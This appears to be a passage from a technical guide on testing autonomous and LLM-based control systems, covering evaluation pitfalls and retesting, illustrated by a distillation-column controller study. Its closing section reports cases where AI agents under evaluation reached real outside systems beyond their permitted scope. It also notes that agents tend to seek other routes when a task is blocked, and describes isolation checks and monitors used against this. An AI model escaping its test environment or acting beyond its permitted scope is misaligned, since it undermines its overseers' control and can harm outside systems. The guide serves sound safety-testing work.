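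Averages over shocks have a similar problem. Windmann and colleagues note that two faults with the same severity on their scale need not be physically equal in size. An average over faults of the same severity therefore depends on how the scale's designers matched them. Testers can combine the failure rates for different shocks by weighting each rate by how often that shock occurs, but they have no such weight for an attack.

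The distillation study shows how badly an average can mislead. Rosenthal compared the agent with a conventional controller on two tasks: bringing the column to its target from a different starting point, and holding it there against disturbances. The figures are the accumulated error that 95 percent of runs stayed below.

| Task | Agent | Conventional controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | 58.6 | 162.1 | 0.36 |
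| Hold the target | 3.90 | 0.38 | 10.2 |

The agent was better than the conventional controller at moving the column to a new state and much worse at keeping it there. Adding the errors for both tasks makes the agent look 2.6 times better overall, while averaging the two ratios makes it look about five times worse. Neither figure is useful to a plant manager, who needs to know how the agent did on each task. Rosenthal recommends using each controller for the task it does well.

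### Checking that the tests are valid

Testers should check that every scenario made the change it was labeled with. In four of the five scenarios in Rosenthal's study, the feed flow rose or fell by 20 percent, or the feed's composition changed by 10 percent in either direction. The fifth was meant to raise the purity target slightly, but Rosenthal discloses that the test program kept the agent's target at its usual value, so nothing changed.

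In that scenario, the two conventional controllers received the new target but the agent did not, so the same label covered two different tests. Under normal operating conditions, the agent's error there was zero to three decimal places, and a reader who trusted the label would conclude that the agent follows a new target perfectly. Averaging over all five scenarios instead of the four real ones would also lower its mean error by a fifth.

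Written predictions can help expose this kind of mistake. Rosenthal had predicted that the gate would block proposals in the fifth scenario, but it blocked none of the 120. A direct check is to log what the plant and the controller received, then compare each shocked run with an unshocked one.

The mislabelled scenario was still useful as a test of normal operation. In one run at another operating point, with no disturbance, the agent's first proposal was so bad that the gate ended the run.

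Some scenarios are impossible to pass. Li and colleagues use the term *false rejection* for failing a vehicle because it didn't do something it physically couldn't do. They avoid this by calculating beforehand whether a safe choice exists. Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to reach a junction and another car is approaching at 15 metres per second. The first car can go ahead only if the other is at least 60 metres away and there is enough free road beyond the junction. Otherwise it has to wait, which is possible only if it can still stop in time. If it can neither go nor stop, the scenario can't be used to judge the autopilot.

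Runs that end early can also distort the results. Rosenthal repeated the study with a second language model, Nemotron-3-Super. On the target-reaching task, 767 of its 800 runs failed to finish. In the other 33, its error was 0.34 times the conventional controller's, about the same ratio as for the first model. A tester who scored only the finished runs would have rated the two models as equals. Rosenthal doesn't count the 33 as confirmation, since they come only from conditions in which the model completed the run. The first model also left about 416 of its 800 runs unfinished, so its good result on this task should be treated with some caution too. A test report should include every unfinished run and the reason it didn't finish.

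The program that judges the runs should be independent of the system being tested. Rosenthal's gate detected 100 percent of dangerous proposals, but as Rosenthal points out, the figure had to be 100 percent because the gate's own simulation decided which proposals counted as dangerous. The gate still let through a series of small changes that each looked safe for the next 30 minutes but together pulled the column away from its target.

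Logs have to be detailed enough to calculate the measures in the report. Rosenthal's program stored the column's state only every five minutes, and in one example the true peak was about 2.7 times the logged one. The runs lasted an hour, and the column didn't get back to within 0.001 of its targets in any of those checked, so the study couldn't compare recovery times. A short trial with frequent logging would show how long the runs need to be and how often to record.

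Finally, testers have to compare the simulator with real equipment. Khan and colleagues point out that no real system behaves exactly like the equations in its simulation. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a study in three stages, each closer to real driving. The researchers first corrupt recorded camera and laser-scanner data. They then check whether the car's own hardware can apply the same corruption fast enough to keep up with live data. In the last stage, they corrupt a real vehicle's live sensor data and observe how it drives.

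For the tank, the team could repeat 50 of the simulated runs on real equipment and compare the margins. Half could be the runs with the smallest margins, where simulator error matters most, and the other half could be chosen at random. If the simulated and real margins differ by up to 1 cm, a simulated margin of 0.7 cm no longer counts as a pass.

### Scenarios kept back and retests

Designers who know the test scenarios can adjust a system until it passes them, often without meaning to cheat. So someone outside the design team should write a separate set of scenarios before testing starts. These should have different start times, sizes and combinations, not just new random seeds, and include at least one kind of shock that the designers haven't practised on.

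A scenario is no longer secret once the designers have seen its result and changed the system in response. The team then has to move it to the known set and write a new one. For attacks, the team also has to search the repaired version again.

Rosenthal adjusted the agent's prompt on a grid of four operating points and ran the evaluation on a grid of sixteen. The separation was imperfect, because some early screening covered corners of the larger grid.

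In the evaluation, the agent sometimes treated the disturbed state of the column as its new target and followed it further and further from the correct purity. The agent's prompt was to minimise the error, but it did not make clear that this meant holding the operator's target. Rosenthal added one line to clarify this. The problem then fell from 6 in 10 runs to none at the worst operating point, and from 5 in 10 to none at a second. Performance at a third point, which had been fine before the change, remained fine.

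This is good evidence that the added line fixed the known problem, but much weaker evidence that the repaired agent is safe, because all 30 retests used the same disturbance, a 20 percent rise in feed flow, at three points already in the evaluation. Ten clean runs at one point still allow a failure rate of 26 percent there. Rosenthal kept the results with the original prompt as the main findings and reported the repair separately, so readers can see which results apply to which version.

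The 10,000-run budget supports claims about only one version of the system. If the team repairs the system halfway through and starts again with the remaining 5,000 runs, divided in the same way, the bounds double to about 0.2 percent for normal operation and 6 percent for each kind of shock. It's better to look for failures early with a small part of the budget. If the team uses 2,000 runs for this early search and 8,000 for the final version, the bounds are about 0.13 and 3.7 percent.

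Some changes happen without the team's knowledge. Rosenthal's program sent an instruction to switch off the first language model's step-by-step reasoning, but the hosting company's software left it on. A system that relies on an outside service can therefore run with different settings from those in its own files. Testers should record the settings in force and rerun a fixed sample of scenarios at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes.

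### Running the tests safely

Adversarial tests create dangerous behaviour on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar cases. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the agents they had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

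Testers have to check the test environment's isolation themselves before every series of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now asks outside testers to follow. By default, the environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model. Before the real tests, the testers have the agent try to break out under close supervision. A monitor watches the runs as they happen and ends any that go beyond the permitted scope.

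Testers should confirm that the agent's task has a solution, because an agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish, possibly outside the test. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "Do not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, an agent told "you have no internet access" may mistake a real system for part of the exercise.

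For a physical plant, the simulated controller should have no route to the real valves. Copying the plant's network addresses into the simulator can easily create one, and a command for the simulated pump could then reach the real pump. Tests on real equipment need a separate safeguard that neither the controller nor the attacker can change, such as a mechanical overflow drain or an emergency stop within reach of a person. The team should start with weak attacks and remove every injected fault afterwards. If the safeguard is triggered, the run counts as a failure of the system under test, even if there was no damage.

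An incident during testing should also lead to new scenarios. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for this kind of misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.
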